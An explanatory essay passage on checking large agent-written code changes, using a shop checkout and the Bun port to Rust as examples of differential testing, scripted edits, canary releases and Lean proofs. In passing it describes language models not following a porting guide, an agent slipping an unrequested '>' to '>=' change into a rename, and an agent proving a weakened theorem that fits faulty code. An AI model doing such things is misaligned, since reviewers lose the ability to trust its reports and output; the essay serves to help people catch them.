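Suppose the online shop rewrites its whole checkout in another language. The team can feed last year's orders to both versions and list every difference:

```
for order in last_years_orders:
    old = old_shop.charge(order)
    new = new_shop.charge(order)
    if old != new:
        print(order.id, old, new)
```

A person then reads the differences instead of the code. If 100,000 orders produce no differences, the rule of thumb for sampled reviews suggests that fewer than about 0.003% of similar orders would differ. This estimate doesn't cover unusual orders, such as those from a country the shop has never served, so the team needs to add such cases.

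The method only tests whether the two versions agree, so it misses bugs they share. If the old checkout wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros and the new one copies the mistake, the list of differences stays empty. There is still good reason to port the code first and fix its bugs in later PRs, because any difference during the port is then a fault. During the comparison, the new version must run on copies of the data, or customers might pay twice.

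According to michaellady, the Bun team didn't run such a comparison and relied on the existing tests. A comparison would have revealed the crash on an odd byte if the inputs had included a file with one, and the misprinted package name if it had covered that command. It would have revealed the storage limit only with a very large project. Since the merge, the team has been feeding automatically generated inputs to Bun's parsers, about 100 billion times by July, which led to around 15 PRs. This testing mainly finds crashes. Running the old parser on the same inputs would also expose wrong answers.

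A literal translation makes these comparisons easier, but it keeps the old design. In a discussion of *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust*, one participant said he would have started by asking which design suits Rust. A redesign may give a better program, but it is harder to check because some differences from the old version are deliberate.

### Reviewing the script instead of its output

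When a change follows one rule throughout, an agent can write a short script that makes the edits. The reviewer reads the script, runs it on the old code and checks that the result matches the PR. For a renamed function in the shop, she could run this in a clean copy of the repository on Linux:

```
pr=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
git switch --detach "$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)"
git grep -lw shipping_cost -- '*.py' |
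  xargs sed -i 's/\bshipping_cost\b/delivery_charge/g'
git diff --exit-code "$pr"
```

The last command prints nothing if the PR contains only the rename. If an agent also changed a `>` to a `>=` on line 173, that line appears by itself, so she doesn't have to find it among 200 harmless ones. She still has to think about what the script might wrongly match, such as the same name in text that customers see.

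This works because a script gives the same result every time. Bun's porting guide was a set of instructions for language models, which may not follow them. According to michaellady, the guide required a status note at the end of every translated file, but only one file had the note after the merge. A later clean-up may have removed the others. Either way, someone who read only the guide would have been wrong about what the files contained.

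### Releasing gradually, with a way back

A change can be merged before it is released to everyone. After the merge on 14 May, the Rust version of Bun was available only as a canary, an early build for people who choose to try it. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Willison (2026) later confirmed this by finding the names of Bun's Rust files inside the program. The first stable release of the Rust version, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August. In the 14 weeks between the merge and the stable release, anyone who had trouble with the canary could go back to version 1.3.14.

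Prisma, a database company, used this period to test the canary against two faults it had seen in the old version. Memory use stayed flat in a long run, and database connections recovered after a pause. Prisma launched a public beta on the canary but did not claim that every connection fault was gone.

Rare faults usually appear only after a lot of use. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, then 1,000 sessions have about a 10% chance of triggering it, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance. Someone also has to notice the fault. A crash produces a report, but a customer may not realise that she paid 5 euros too much for delivery. Use by ordinary customers is poor evidence about security, because they rarely send the inputs an attacker would.

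The team also needs to be able to return to the old version. If the new checkout saves orders in a format the old one can't read, the shop can't simply switch back after a day of sales. The team should test the switch back on a copy of the data before any customer uses the new code.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Tests, comparisons and gradual releases cover only the cases that somebody ran. So does Miri, a tool that looks for memory errors in Rust programs as they run. Its documentation warns that a clean result doesn't show that the code is sound. A formal proof can cover every possible input.

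Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. This example describes the delivery charge in cents and proves that it is zero from 50 euros upwards:

```
def charge (total : Nat) : Nat :=
  if 5000 ≤ total then 0 else 500

theorem free_from_50 (total : Nat) (h : 5000 ≤ total) :
    charge total = 0 := by
  simp [charge, h]
```

The definition gives the rule. The theorem is that the charge is 0 for every whole number `total` that is at least 5,000. The last line is the proof. Lean turns it into elementary steps, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each one. Even if a proof ran to 100,000 lines, nobody would have to read them to know that the theorem follows from the definitions. An agent can write the proof by trial and error, because a wrong one fails the check.

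People still have to read the definitions and the theorem. If the agent writes `5000 < total` in the theorem's condition, the theorem leaves out orders of exactly 50 euros, and an agent could also prove it for the original faulty code. The kernel would accept that proof because the theorem is true, even though it isn't what the shop promised.

Other mistakes are harder to see. `Nat` is Lean's type for whole numbers from zero up, and subtracting a larger `Nat` from a smaller one gives zero. A theorem that no customer pays less than zero is therefore true of any function that returns a `Nat`, whatever its code does. If a customer uses a 10-euro voucher on a 5-euro basket, the Lean version charges nothing, while a Python version may compute minus 5 euros. The proof covers only the Lean version, so somebody has to show that the shop's actual program behaves the same way. Lean also accepts an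 unfinished proof that contains the word `sorry`, though it gives a warning. The command `#print axioms free_from_50` shows whether the theorem `free_from_50` depends on an unfinished proof.

Mathematicians now face the same problem of volume as code reviewers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. At two days per manuscript, one specialist would need almost six working years to read them all. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

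When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can go straight to comparing the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the manuscript. This can still take expertise, because the Lean theorem may cover fewer cases than the text or define a term differently. For results without a Lean proof, someone has to follow the whole argument.

A program's correct behavior is often harder to state than a theorem. The rule for delivery charges takes a few lines, and a team could reasonably prove that the code follows it, or do the same for a similar small part of a program. A proof of the whole Bun port would need a formal description of how both versions behave with files, networks and millions of existing programs, and that description might itself be too long for anyone to check.
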